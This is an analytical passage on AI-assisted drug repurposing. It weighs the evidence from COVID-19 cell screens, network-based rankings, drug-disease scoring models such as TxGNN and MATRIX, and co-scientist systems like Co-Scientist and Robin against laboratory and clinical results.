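The cheapest laboratory check is a cell screen. To look for antiviral drugs, researchers put living cells into hundreds of small wells, add a different drug or dose to each, and then add the virus. Later they measure how much the virus has grown and how many cells are still alive. They count the living cells because a drug that kills the cells also stops the virus. A drug that reduces infection and leaves the cells alive is an *in vitro hit*, meaning it works in a dish.

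*Network medicine framework for identifying drug-repurposing opportunities for COVID-19* (Morselli Gysi, do Valle and colleagues, 2021) reports a screen of 918 drugs in VeroE6 cells, which come from the kidney of an African green monkey, at doses from 8 nanomolar to 8 micromolar. Of the 918 drugs, 806 had no detectable effect on the virus, 35 were toxic to the cells, 40 had a weak effect on the virus and 37 had a strong one. The researchers counted both weak and strong effects as hits, for a hit rate of 8.4% (77 of 918). Counting only strong effects would give 4.0%.

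A screen like this also misses some good drugs. Much of the damage in severe COVID-19 comes from an overreaction of the immune system, which a well of kidney cells doesn't have. Morselli Gysi and colleagues point out that a drug that calms the immune response without slowing the virus would not show up as a hit.

### Hit rates with and without prior knowledge

The simplest search uses no prior knowledge and tests every available compound. The ReFRAME library was built for this purpose. *The ReFRAME library as a comprehensive drug repurposing library* describes about 12,000 compounds, of which 38% are approved drugs and 59% had at least entered clinical trials. One team tested the whole library against SARS-CoV-2 in VeroE6 cells and found 100 compounds that inhibited infection, a hit rate of 0.8%. *Drug repurposing screens identify chemical entities for the development of COVID-19 interventions*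 reports another ReFRAME screen, in human cells, which found 90 compounds, a hit rate slightly under 0.8%.

Morselli Gysi and colleagues tried to do better by ranking the drugs before testing them. Laboratory work had identified 332 human proteins that bind to the virus's proteins. The team located these on a map of about 330,000 known interactions between human proteins, then ranked 6,340 drugs by how close each drug's targets were to the 332 proteins. They used three kinds of algorithm in twelve versions, froze the rankings on 15 April 2020 and only then ran the screen. A program called CRank combined the twelve lists into one.

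The paper reports that nine of CRank's top 100 drugs were hits, and calls this 9% an order-of-magnitude improvement on the 0.8% from the unguided ReFRAME screen. But the two figures come from different screens, with different libraries and definitions of a hit. The proper comparison is with the hit rate across all 918 drugs in the paper's own screen, which was 8.4%. A hundred drugs picked at random from those 918 would include eight or nine hits on average, and would do at least as well as CRank's top 100 nearly half the time. CRank's top 200 contained 13 hits, compared with about 17 expected in a random 200.

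| Search | Drugs tested | Active in cells | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ReFRAME library, monkey cells | about 12,000 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Whole ReFRAME library, human cells | about 12,000 | 90 | 0.8% |
| All drugs in the network study's screen | 918 | 77 | 8.4% |
| CRank's top 100 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| CRank's top 200 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| Drugs a physician picked from CRank's top tenth | 74 | 21 | 28% |

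The best of the twelve rankings placed a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen inactive drug 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the hits were not at the top of the list, where a laboratory that can run only 100 tests needs them.

The AI-based rankings were much better at predicting what doctors would try. On the day the team froze its predictions, 37 of the 918 drugs were already in COVID-19 trials. One AI ranking put 12 of them in its top 100, three times as many as expected by chance. Sourati and Evans's model was also good at predicting what doctors would try. Such rankings will therefore look more accurate when checked against lists of trials than against results in cells.

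The last row of the table shows a threefold improvement, but some of it may come from higher doses. A physician went through the top tenth of CRank's list and removed drugs with serious known toxicity and near-duplicates from the same class, and 21 of the 74 remaining drugs were hits. The team tested these 74 at doses up to 20 micromolar instead of 8, and a higher dose makes a hit more likely. Nobody tested a random set of drugs at the higher doses, so we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from the physician.

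Other guided searches from the pandemic have similar gaps. In *Computationally prioritized drugs inhibit SARS-CoV-2 infection and syncytia formation*, a team ranked almost 8,000 drugs, tested 23 and found two that worked (8.7%), but had no unranked drugs for comparison. *Identification of SARS-CoV-2–induced pathways reveals drug repurposing strategies* names 200 promising drugs and cites the 40 already in trials as evidence that the method works. Its abstract reports that two drugs slowed the virus in cells, but not how many the researchers tried.

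*Predicting high-throughput screening results with scalable literature-based discovery methods*, by Cohen and colleagues, had reported a better-designed test in 2014. Their program used statements extracted from medical papers to look for drugs connected to prostate cancer in the same way as known treatments are. Cohen and colleagues compared its ranking with a laboratory screen of a large drug library against prostate cancer cells, in which few drugs were active. Because the screen covered the whole library, the test could count every inactive drug that the program ranked highly as an error, which time-sliced tests can't do. The program could also list the published statements behind each prediction, which a cell screen can't provide.

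### Screening pairs of drugs

Two drugs together sometimes do what neither does alone, but there are far more pairs to test than single drugs. The 918 drugs in the network study make 420,903 pairs, and ReFRAME's 12,000 compounds make about 72 million. Testing a pair at only four doses of each drug takes 16 wells, so screening every ReFRAME pair would take more than a billion wells.

Researchers avoid testing every pair by fixing one of the two drugs, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the library rather than with its square. After the human-cell ReFRAME screen, researchers combined its hits with remdesivir, an antiviral that US regulators had approved for COVID-19. Nineteen of the hits added to remdesivir's effect, and two compounds were synergistic with it, meaning that the combined effect was greater than the drugs' separate effects would predict. The two active drugs found among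 23 inhibited the virus more strongly, and at lower doses, when tested together.

The shortcut of starting from hits misses any good pair in which both drugs look inactive on their own.

### One side effect behind many hits

By 2021, scientists had reported that more than 1,900 drugs and experimental compounds acted against the coronavirus in cells. This was suspicious because almost all of them targeted human proteins and had nothing obvious in common. Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues (2021) give an explanation in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*.

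The team had first thought that blocking human proteins called sigma receptors might stop the virus, because several active drugs bound to them. But when the researchers tested more than 50 molecules, the ones that bound most tightly were not the ones that worked best. Two close relatives of PB28, a potent compound, did not bind to the receptors but still stopped the virus.

The active molecules did share a positive charge and a fatty structure, a combination that chemists call cationic amphiphilic. Such drugs build up in the compartments where a cell breaks down its fats, and they can cause phospholipidosis, a side effect in which fats accumulate and the cell fills with foamy-looking membranes. The coronavirus copies itself inside membrane bubbles that it makes from the cell's fats, so disrupting these fats could slow the virus.

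Tummino and colleagues measured phospholipidosis and antiviral activity over a range of doses for 16 drugs that cause phospholipidosis. The more phospholipidosis a drug caused, the less virus there was, and the relationship explained about 65% of the variation. They then predicted that four drugs known to cause phospholipidosis would stop the virus, and all four did. They also predicted, from their chemistry alone, that another five reported antiviral hits would cause phospholipidosis, and all five did.

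To estimate how common the problem was, researchers collected 310 hits from twelve published screens. Based on their charge and fat solubility, 60% were likely to be cationic amphiphilic, and 34% of the total also closely resembled drugs known to cause phospholipidosis. So about 105 to 186 of the hits were suspect.

Drugs that act on the virus in cells by causing phospholipidosis could still be useful if the same effect helped patients. Researchers gave four of the most potent ones to infected mice, in groups of four or five. The drugs reached concentrations in the lungs 10 to 1,000 times as high as they had needed in cells, yet had little effect on the virus, while remdesivir cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A longer course of amiodarone, one of the four, did not help either. The mice did not develop visible phospholipidosis, so the experiment doesn't prove that the effect would be useless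 if it occurred, but patients are unlikely to benefit from an effect that is so hard to produce in an animal.

In *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*, Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023) dispute the mechanism. They point out that one of the suspect drugs, the malaria drug chloroquine, doesn't stop the virus in the human lung cell line Calu-3, whereas another, the antidepressant fluoxetine, works both there and in slices of human lung. They conclude that the result depends on the kind of cell. In monkey kidney cells the virus enters mainly through acidic compartments, which chloroquine disrupts, but in lung cells it can use an enzyme on the surface to enter directly.

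On either account, many of the hits in VeroE6 cells came from the test system and would not carry over to patients. As a verifier, the screen had a high false-positive rate, and its errors were systematic, so repeating it in the same cells would only have reproduced them. Tummino and colleagues recommend a much more useful check, a simple cell test for phospholipidosis before any hit goes further. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* has since reported such tests for more than 5,000 drugs, along with a model that flags drugs likely to cause phospholipidosis before a screen begins.

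Skipping this check was expensive. Tummino and colleagues counted 316 clinical trials that tested drugs suspected of causing phospholipidosis against COVID-19. Of these, 57% tested chloroquine or its relative hydroxychloroquine, and the remaining 136 tested 33 other drugs. The team roughly estimates that the trials may have cost over $6 billion, or about $19 million each, which is far more than a cell test would cost.

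### What worked in patients

Morselli Gysi and colleagues then tested 11 of the 13 hits from CRank's top 200 in human liver cells, and six reduced infection. They left out the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, which others had tested many times. Their paper gives the success rate as 62%, which matches eight out of 13 and so seems to count the two omitted drugs as successes.

By then, RECOVERY, a large British trial, had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The trial randomly assigned hospital patients to various treatments, and 27% of those on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those on usual care. It tested whether at least nine medicines already on the market reduced deaths, and three did.

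| Drug | Usual purpose | Deaths within 28 days, with drug | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | Steroid for inflammation | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Tocilizumab | Rheumatoid arthritis | 31% | 35% |
| Baricitinib | Rheumatoid arthritis | 12% | 14% |

Like hydroxychloroquine, the HIV combination lopinavir–ritonavir, the antibiotic azithromycin, the gout drug colchicine, aspirin and the diabetes drug empagliflozin made no detectable difference to deaths.

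Three out of nine is a higher hit rate than any of the cell screens achieved, and on a much harder test. It isn't the hit rate of a search, though, because an expert panel chose the nine from a great many proposals, and nobody has a full count of those.

All three successful drugs calm the immune system, so a test of viral growth in kidney cells was poorly suited to finding them. Doctors had long used steroids for inflamed lungs, and tocilizumab for a dangerous immune reaction to some cancer treatments. BenevolentAI's researchers suggested baricitinib after searching the literature, both because they expected it to keep the virus out of cells and because it reduces inflammation. Its benefit probably came from reducing inflammation.

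Antivirals also had some success, mainly those that chemists had designed to interfere with viruses. The top candidate in the human-cell ReFRAME screen was molnupiravir, which introduces errors when a virus copies its genes. In a trial of unvaccinated patients at high risk, 6.8% of those who took it were hospitalized or died, compared with 9.7% on placebo. A later British trial of more than 25,000 mostly vaccinated people found no reduction in hospitalizations or deaths. The screen did not uncover a hidden connection, because molnupiravir was already in a late-stage COVID-19 trial when the results appeared.

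CRank's first choice, ritonavir, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a prediction was right. This HIV drug had no effect on the virus in the team's cells. *Looking at COVID-19 from a Systems Biology Perspective* reports that ritonavir combined with lopinavir had no significant benefit for severely ill patients. Pfizer later combined ritonavir with a new antiviral, nirmatrelvir, and the pair, sold as Paxlovid, reduced hospitalisation and death in high-risk patients who took it early. Ritonavir helps by slowing the breakdown of nirmatrelvir in the body, which is not why CRank ranked it first.

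### Evidence from human genes

Human genetics can help predict, before any trial, which drugs will work in patients. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a particular protein more or less active. If those people get a disease less often, a drug that has the same effect on the protein may prevent or treat it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (*Nature*, 2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues tested this against the histories of thousands of drug programmes. They found that drugs whose targets had genetic support for the disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first clinical trials to approval as drugs without it.

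If 8% of programmes without genetic support succeed, about 21% of those with it would. A developer would then need about five programmes for each approval instead of 12 or 13. A filter that improved a cell screen's hit rate by the same factor would save far less money, because it would avoid cell tests rather than trials.

The finding doesn't show that every old drug with genetic support is worth trying, since the data come mostly from new drugs, and developers may have dropped weakly supported programmes for other reasons. Most pairs of targets and diseases also lack genetic support. Much of the support that exists comes from genome studies of very large numbers of people over the past two decades, so this improvement in the hit rate came largely from new facts. But once those facts are public, comparing them with a list of 4,000 approved drugs takes little computation.

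Other databases may hold similar signals. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a team of AI agents that analysed 55,984 clinical trials and linked a drug's progress through them to how specific its target is to particular cell types. The analysis was retrospective, and the system's developers say its hypotheses need further testing.

### Scoring every pair

Several groups now use AI to score all possible pairs of drugs and diseases. Huang and colleagues' model, TxGNN, covers 7,957 drugs and drug candidates and 17,080 diseases, which makes 136 million pairs. It is trained on a graph that connects drugs, diseases, genes and other concepts, and that includes 9,388 known uses of drugs. If a disease has no treatment, the model uses what it has learned about diseases with similar neighbors in the graph. A second module finds the chain of links that mattered most to each prediction, like the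 chain from fish oil through blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome.

Earlier models did well on a test that was too easy. Developers hid some known treatments at random and tested whether the model could recover them. But a model trained on the fact that one antidepressant treats both depression and anxiety can infer that a similar one does too. On this test, TxGNN scored 0.913 and the best earlier model 0.873, on a scale where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. When Huang and colleagues hid all the treatments for each test disease, TxGNN beat the next best model by 19%. When they removed whole areas of medicine, together with part of the biological data about them, the gains ranged from 0.5% to 59%, depending on the area.

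These tests show that TxGNN can recover treatments that doctors already know. It is harder to tell how often its new predictions are right. Huang and colleagues report that many of them agree with off-label prescriptions in a large health system. That is evidence that the predictions are sensible, but it also means that doctors had already thought of those treatments. About one in 14,500 of the 136 million drug-disease pairs is a known use. If undiscovered uses are about as rare, even a small false-positive rate would produce far more false leads than real ones, as in the earlier calculation for day-dreaming over pairs of facts. *BioPathNet* reports that a newer model beats TxGNN on the same benchmark, but this too measures recovery of known treatments.

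Every Cure has taken its predictions further than most groups have. Its platform, also called MATRIX, scores all 75 million pairs. The nonprofit publishes the scores with a warning that they indicate biological plausibility, not repurposing potential. A run used to take 100 days and now takes about 17 hours, according to *Every Cure*, a customer story by Google Cloud, which supplies the computers. Medical staff then assess the highest-ranked pairs, and a council of outside scientists and former regulators endorses the ones worth pursuing. Every Cure's annual report gives the numbers at each stage.

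| Stage | Pairs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 75 million | |
| Assessed so far | about 8,000 | 0.01% |
| Medical review | 99 | 1.2% |
| Deep-dive review | 16 | 16% |
| Endorsed by the council | 11 | 69% |
| Active programmes | 9 | 82% |

Medical staff set aside almost 99% of the pairs they assessed. They also consider whether a treatment is feasible and would make enough difference to patients, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong about all of those pairs. But the high proportion shows that the scores replace little of their judgement. The staff assess more than 1,000 pairs a month, and at that pace the whole list would take about 6,000 years. A faster run lets the developers improve the model more often, but gives the reviewers no extra time.

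Some of the nine programmes did not start from an AI prediction, since Every Cure also takes ideas from doctors and patients. Some are not new combinations either, such as injecting lidocaine, a cheap local anaesthetic, around a breast tumour before surgery. Google Cloud's page cites evidence that this may reduce the risk of the cancer spreading by up to 29% at five years. The connection was already in print, but no one has a financial reason to change standard practice. More than 80% of approved drugs are off patent, so few companies would profit from proving a new use.

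### Which stage sets the cost

In February 2026, ARPA-H agreed to provide up to $76 million over three years for the next stage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly-based Every Cure gets $76M in funding from ARPA-H* (2026) reports that the money will pay for laboratory studies of at least 20 drugs and clinical trials of another ten. These figures and the funnel above allow a rough estimate of what a successful repurposing would cost.

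Suppose a scoring run costs $100,000, assessing one pair costs $200, and the whole $76 million goes on the 20 laboratory studies and ten trials. Suppose also that three of the ten trials succeed, about the same rate as for the nine drugs in RECOVERY. Scoring and assessment then cost $1.7 million, and each success costs $25.9 million, including testing. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

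| Change | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| None | $25.9 million |
| Scoring is free | $25.9 million |
| Assessment costs half as much | $25.6 million |
| Laboratory studies and trials cost half as much | $13.2 million |
| Six of the ten trials succeed | $13.0 million |
| One of the ten trials succeeds | $77.7 million |

Most of the cost is in testing. Making computation free would save about $33,000 per success, while a model that doubled the success rate in trials would save $13 million. More computation could help only indirectly, by improving the ranking enough that better candidates reach the trials.

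The estimate leaves out the cost of building the platform. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Every Cure had already received $108 million in federal support, part of which was a contract to develop MATRIX. Spread over three successes, this is $36 million each, more than the cost of testing. Every Cure won't have to build the platform again for its next ten drugs, but each of them will need its own trial. A small early trial may also not be enough to change how doctors treat a disease, in which case each success would cost more than estimated.

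Even so, repurposing looks cheaper than inventing a drug. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts the cost of developing a new drug at up to $2.6 billion, and according to Google Cloud's page, advancing an existing one costs roughly 1% as much. That would be $26 million, close to the estimate above, but the match depends on the assumed success rate.

### AI-proposed treatments in patients

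Few drugs discovered with AI's help have reached clinical trials. Bilodeau reports that they tend to do better than conventional drugs in phase 1, the smallest stage, which mainly tests safety. This advantage may not last into later stages, which test whether a drug works. Safety depends largely on a molecule's chemistry, which models can learn from plenty of data, but a safe drug can still target the wrong protein.

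Such drugs have had mixed results in trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule against it. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The trial was small and short, but it was randomised. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but abandoned it after it did not get past an early trial.

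In a case closer to repurposing, researchers screened about 2,100 known drugs and other active compounds on cells that modelled cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. One of the best candidates, the antioxidant tempol, became the lead drug of Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells. Tempol passed a safety trial, but Recursion stopped developing it in 2025 because longer follow-up of patients had not confirmed early signs of benefit.

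The best-known result from the models that score every drug-disease pair concerns a single patient. A 2025 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describes a man with a severe form of Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the organs. He was preparing to enter hospice care when his doctors gave him adalimumab, an arthritis drug that ranked first among the model's predictions for the disease, and he went into remission. The prediction came before the treatment, so it can't have been fitted to the result. But in patients with this form of the disease, the team also measured a high level of the protein that adalimumab blocks, and one remission can't show how many of the model's other first choices would work.

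Larger tests have begun. In February 2026 the nonprofit Cures Within Reach (2026) announced that it would fund six clinical trials of drug–disease matches predicted by AI. The matches include an anti-nausea drug for CLIFAHDD, an extremely rare childhood disease, and a diabetes drug for patients with reduced consciousness. The nonprofit's page on the programme, *AI Validation*, gives a limit of $100,000 per trial and describes getting predicted matches into trials as a bottleneck. Agents built on language models have also proposed candidates for leukaemia and for liver and eye diseases.

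Six trials are too few to measure a hit rate precisely. If a third of the predictions were right and the trials never erred, all six would still fail 9% of the time. If only one in twenty were right, at least one would succeed 26% of the time. At $100,000 each, the trials are also likely to be small, and small trials often miss real benefits. But the six trials test predictions made before anyone knew the answers, and if the organisers publish all the results, the count will include the failures.

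## AI co-scientist systems

A model that scores drug-disease pairs is limited to the drugs and diseases it is given. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that take a research goal in ordinary language and propose hypotheses of almost any form, such as a drug, a protein to block, or an explanation for a puzzling observation. The best known is Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini 2.0 language models and first described in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May 2026, gives the full account. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the system as a remedy for too much information and too few good ideas, and calls the search for those ideas "a significant bottleneck for progress".

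### From a goal to a ranked list

A scientist types in a goal, with any constraints or preferences. A supervisor program turns this input into a plan and assigns the work to six agents, each of which is Gemini with different instructions.

The generation agent produces the first hypotheses. It searches the web, summarises what it finds and looks for gaps. It also stages debates between imaginary experts and looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

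The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick first review, without a literature search, throws out the obviously flawed ones. A second review searches for earlier work, and a third breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately. When Gottweis and colleagues removed this agent's search tools, the system produced more hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

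The ranking agent runs a tournament in which Gemini compares hypotheses two at a time and decides which is better. For the top hypotheses, it first simulates a debate of several rounds, while the rest get a single comparison. The results update each hypothesis's Elo rating, which starts at 1,200. In the Elo system, invented for chess, the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Under the usual formula, a player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 76% of the time.

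The other three agents support the tournament. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and pair similar hypotheses in matches. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones by fixing a weakness, simplifying, combining the best parts of several, or deliberately going in another direction. It never overwrites the original, so each new version has to win its own matches. The meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round, and writes the overview that the scientist reads.

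This loop does not retrain Gemini, so the system improves within a run only because the instructions and the pool of hypotheses change. Gemini both generates and verifies the hypotheses until a person or a laboratory takes over.

### Ratings that rise with computation

Gottweis and colleagues report that the system's hypotheses get better the longer it runs. For each of 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, they divided the hypotheses into ten equal groups in the order the system wrote them. The best rating in each group and the average of its top ten ratings both rose from the first group to the last. The ratings hadn't levelled off by the end, so the team suggests that more test-time compute could bring further gains, at least for tractable problems that suit this kind of search.

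A rising rating shows that Gemini rated later hypotheses above earlier ones. One would expect this even if the science weren't improving, because the meta-review agent keeps passing the judge's criticisms to the other agents. A proposal that avoids those criticisms will win more matches whether or not it is more likely to survive an experiment. The team acknowledged in the first version of its paper that the rating might favour qualities that don't match accuracy or what scientists want.

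The comparison also follows progress within runs rather than comparing runs with different budgets, so unlike the cost curves for theorem proving, it can't show how much a tenfold increase in spending improves results. Some newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, earned competitive ratings with much less computation, so a better model could replace some of the search, as happened in mathematics.

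The team tested the ratings by giving Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It treated each question as a research goal and grouped the answers by rating. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. So the tournament rewards correctness to some extent. But a careful reader can usually find the mistake in a wrong exam answer, whereas a hypothesis about a disease can contain no such mistake and still be false, which only an experiment can show.

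In a separate, smaller test, biomedical experts ranked four systems' hypotheses for 11 of the goals, which the experts had written themselves. The systems were Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1, and the experts did not know which had produced each answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, and the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

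Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is hardly better than chance, though. If the experts had ranked the four answers at random, each system would average 2.5, and with 11 rankings a given system would do at least as well as Co-Scientist about 40% of the time. In the tournament, Co-Scientist clearly beat the same rivals, and four language models acting as judges all preferred it too. The experts may agree with the models about which system is best, but their rankings are little evidence that the difference is large.

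### Leukaemia drugs

Laboratory tests are a better check, and Google's collaborators ran several on drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The search started with 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 pairs.

Co-Scientist ranked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and oncologists chose five of the top 30, mainly drugs that act on several of the processes involved in relapse and resistance. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, and two (pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate) did not. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper report the same counts.

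The best of the three, the melanoma drug binimetinib, shows that good results in cells may not hold in patients. It halved growth in most of the leukaemia cell lines at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar, and a non-leukaemic line needed much more. But in an earlier phase 2 trial, binimetinib on its own had done little for patients with relapsed AML. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet had treatment, which nobody has tested.

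In the second search, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML. The experts picked the top three from the system's list, and one, an experimental compound called KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other researchers had already studied IRE1α as a target in AML, as the system's review noted, but not with KIRA6.

The 2026 version of the paper reports tests of KIRA6 on more kinds of cell than the first version, including non-leukaemic blood cells as a control. The table gives the concentration that halved the growth of each kind.

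| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nanomolar |

Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control. In the other three leukaemia lines the gap was negligible or reversed, because KIRA6 harmed the control cells at a lower dose than it harmed HL-60 or MOLM-13. KIRA6 is therefore a hit in one of four leukaemia lines if a hit has to spare other cells. The first version of the paper reported 517 nanomolar for MOLM-13, about a third of the later figure. They report that the two failed drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, where KIRA6 was also weakest, so the contrast between one success and two failures is less sharp than it seems.

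The third search was for drug combinations. The 2,300 approved drugs alone form 2.6 million pairs and about 2 billion sets of three. The team tested seven combinations proposed by Co-Scientist, some of which included experimental compounds. In MOLM-13 cells, most of the combinations had a larger effect than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other. The paper presents this as evidence that the system can find good combinations without a large screen. To support that claim, the team would also have needed to test combinations the system did not propose, because it is unclear how often an arbitrary pair of cancer drugs would do as well in MOLM-13 cells.

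### Liver fibrosis, with a human competitor

Only the liver study has a comparison of this kind. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, studies liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. His laboratory grows organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells, and triggers scarring in them with the signalling protein TGFβ.

For *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the genes themselves. They followed up three of its fifteen top-ranked hypotheses. The targets were three families of proteins to block: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Peltz picked two other targets from the literature. He chose EZH2 because blocking it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, and SMARCA2/4 because it interacts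 with proteins that are active in scarred livers.

Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets, HDAC and BRD4, stopped the scarring without poisoning the cells. The HDAC drug was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for a cancer. All three BRD4 drugs the laboratory tried worked. The drug against the third target, DNMT1, failed and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's choices reduced scarring.

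Two of the system's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, which is promising, but the sample is very small. If two of the five targets work and the five are split at random into groups of three and two, both working targets land in the group of three 30% of the time. One scientist also isn't a representative sample of experts. And people had chosen the system's three targets from a list of fifteen, while nobody filtered Peltz's.

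The novelty of the result is also disputed. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) says that one of the two successful drugs had been linked to the disease in only a handful of papers. Steven O'Reilly, of the British biotech company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were all well-established antifibrotics and that there was nothing new in the result. The literature supports O'Reilly at least on BRD4, which a 2015 PNAS paper proposed in its title as a new target for treating liver fibrosis. Google DeepMind also says that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. In Guan and colleagues' paper, the 91% refers to changes in how the cells package their DNA, not to the amount of scar tissue.

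If O'Reilly is right, Co-Scientist's work was useful but less impressive than discovery. It searched a large literature and found targets that worked, while a specialist in the same disease picked two that didn't.

### A bacterial puzzle with an unpublished answer

For another test, Google used a question whose answer only a few people knew. Some pieces of DNA spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One family, called cf-PICIs, makes its own capsid, the shell that carries DNA, but needs a tail from a phage to enter the next cell. These pieces of DNA can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why identical cf-PICIs turn up in very different species. They found that the capsids can attach to tails from many different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

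Before that work was public, the researchers gave Co-Scientist a one-page background document and two earlier papers, and asked the same question. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of diverse phages. It also proposed four other lines of research, including transfer by direct contact between cells.

The answer wasn't in print, so the model can't simply have memorised it, but published work came very close to it. One of the two papers the researchers supplied described the discovery of cf-PICIs, and its title says that this family "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". According to New Scientist, the group believed at the time that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and learned later that they also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The magazine suggested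 that the system may have found the answer because it overlooked a restriction that had held the scientists back.

Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. Like the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, the hypothesis combined known facts, but it was much easier to find because a person had already placed the key papers side by side. The system took two days to combine the pieces, while the experiments that confirmed the answer belonged to a research programme going back about a decade.

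The test also covered only one question, which the researchers chose because they knew the answer. To measure a hit rate, researchers could ask the system, say, 50 questions that different laboratories have answered but not published, and count how often the answer appears among its first five suggestions.

### Robin and an eye disease

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, went further with Robin, which *Nature* published alongside Co-Scientist. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), describes Robin as the first multi-agent system to automate both hypothesis generation and data analysis in experimental biology. People still do the laboratory work. Two agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses experimental results, according to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine.

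The goal was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a common cause of blindness. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, normally engulfs the debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells engulf more debris, and suggested candidates. The scientists tested ten of them in cells, and Finch picked out Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment to see which genes the compound affected, and then used the first results to propose a second set of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, worked better than Y-27632. It is also a ROCK inhibitor, and people in Japan already take it for glaucoma.

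FutureHouse (2025) has since added tests in human retinal pigment cells taken directly from tissue. It also added a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily clock. FutureHouse says nobody has used KL001 in people or proposed it for AMD.

Whether using ripasudil for dry AMD was a new idea depends on how one describes the idea. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse said it knew of no other group that had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD, and that people would have struggled to reach the hypothesis without its agents. Critics on Twitter called it obvious. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, took this as a compliment because it meant people believed the result. FutureHouse agreed that the finding was no "move 37".

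Two papers from 2020 contain much of the idea. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* tested the same drug on the same kind of cell and noted that inflammation of these cells can lead to AMD. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia et al., 2020) described a system to screen for drugs that make these cells engulf more debris. Neither paper said that ripasudil would do this, but combining them took only a short step, and a program that follows shared terms through the literature could probably have listed ripasudil as a candidate.

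Robin reached ripasudil after the first experiment had shown that a ROCK inhibitor worked. That experiment did most to narrow the search, since going from one drug to another in the same class is a step any pharmacologist would take. Robin therefore needed a new experimental result as well as published facts.

FutureHouse says the project took two and a half months from start to finished manuscript, which is very fast for biology. But the result is only a change in how cells behave in a dish, which is the same weakness the antiviral hits in monkey kidney cells had. No trial has tested whether ripasudil preserves sight in patients with dry AMD.

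### Kosmos

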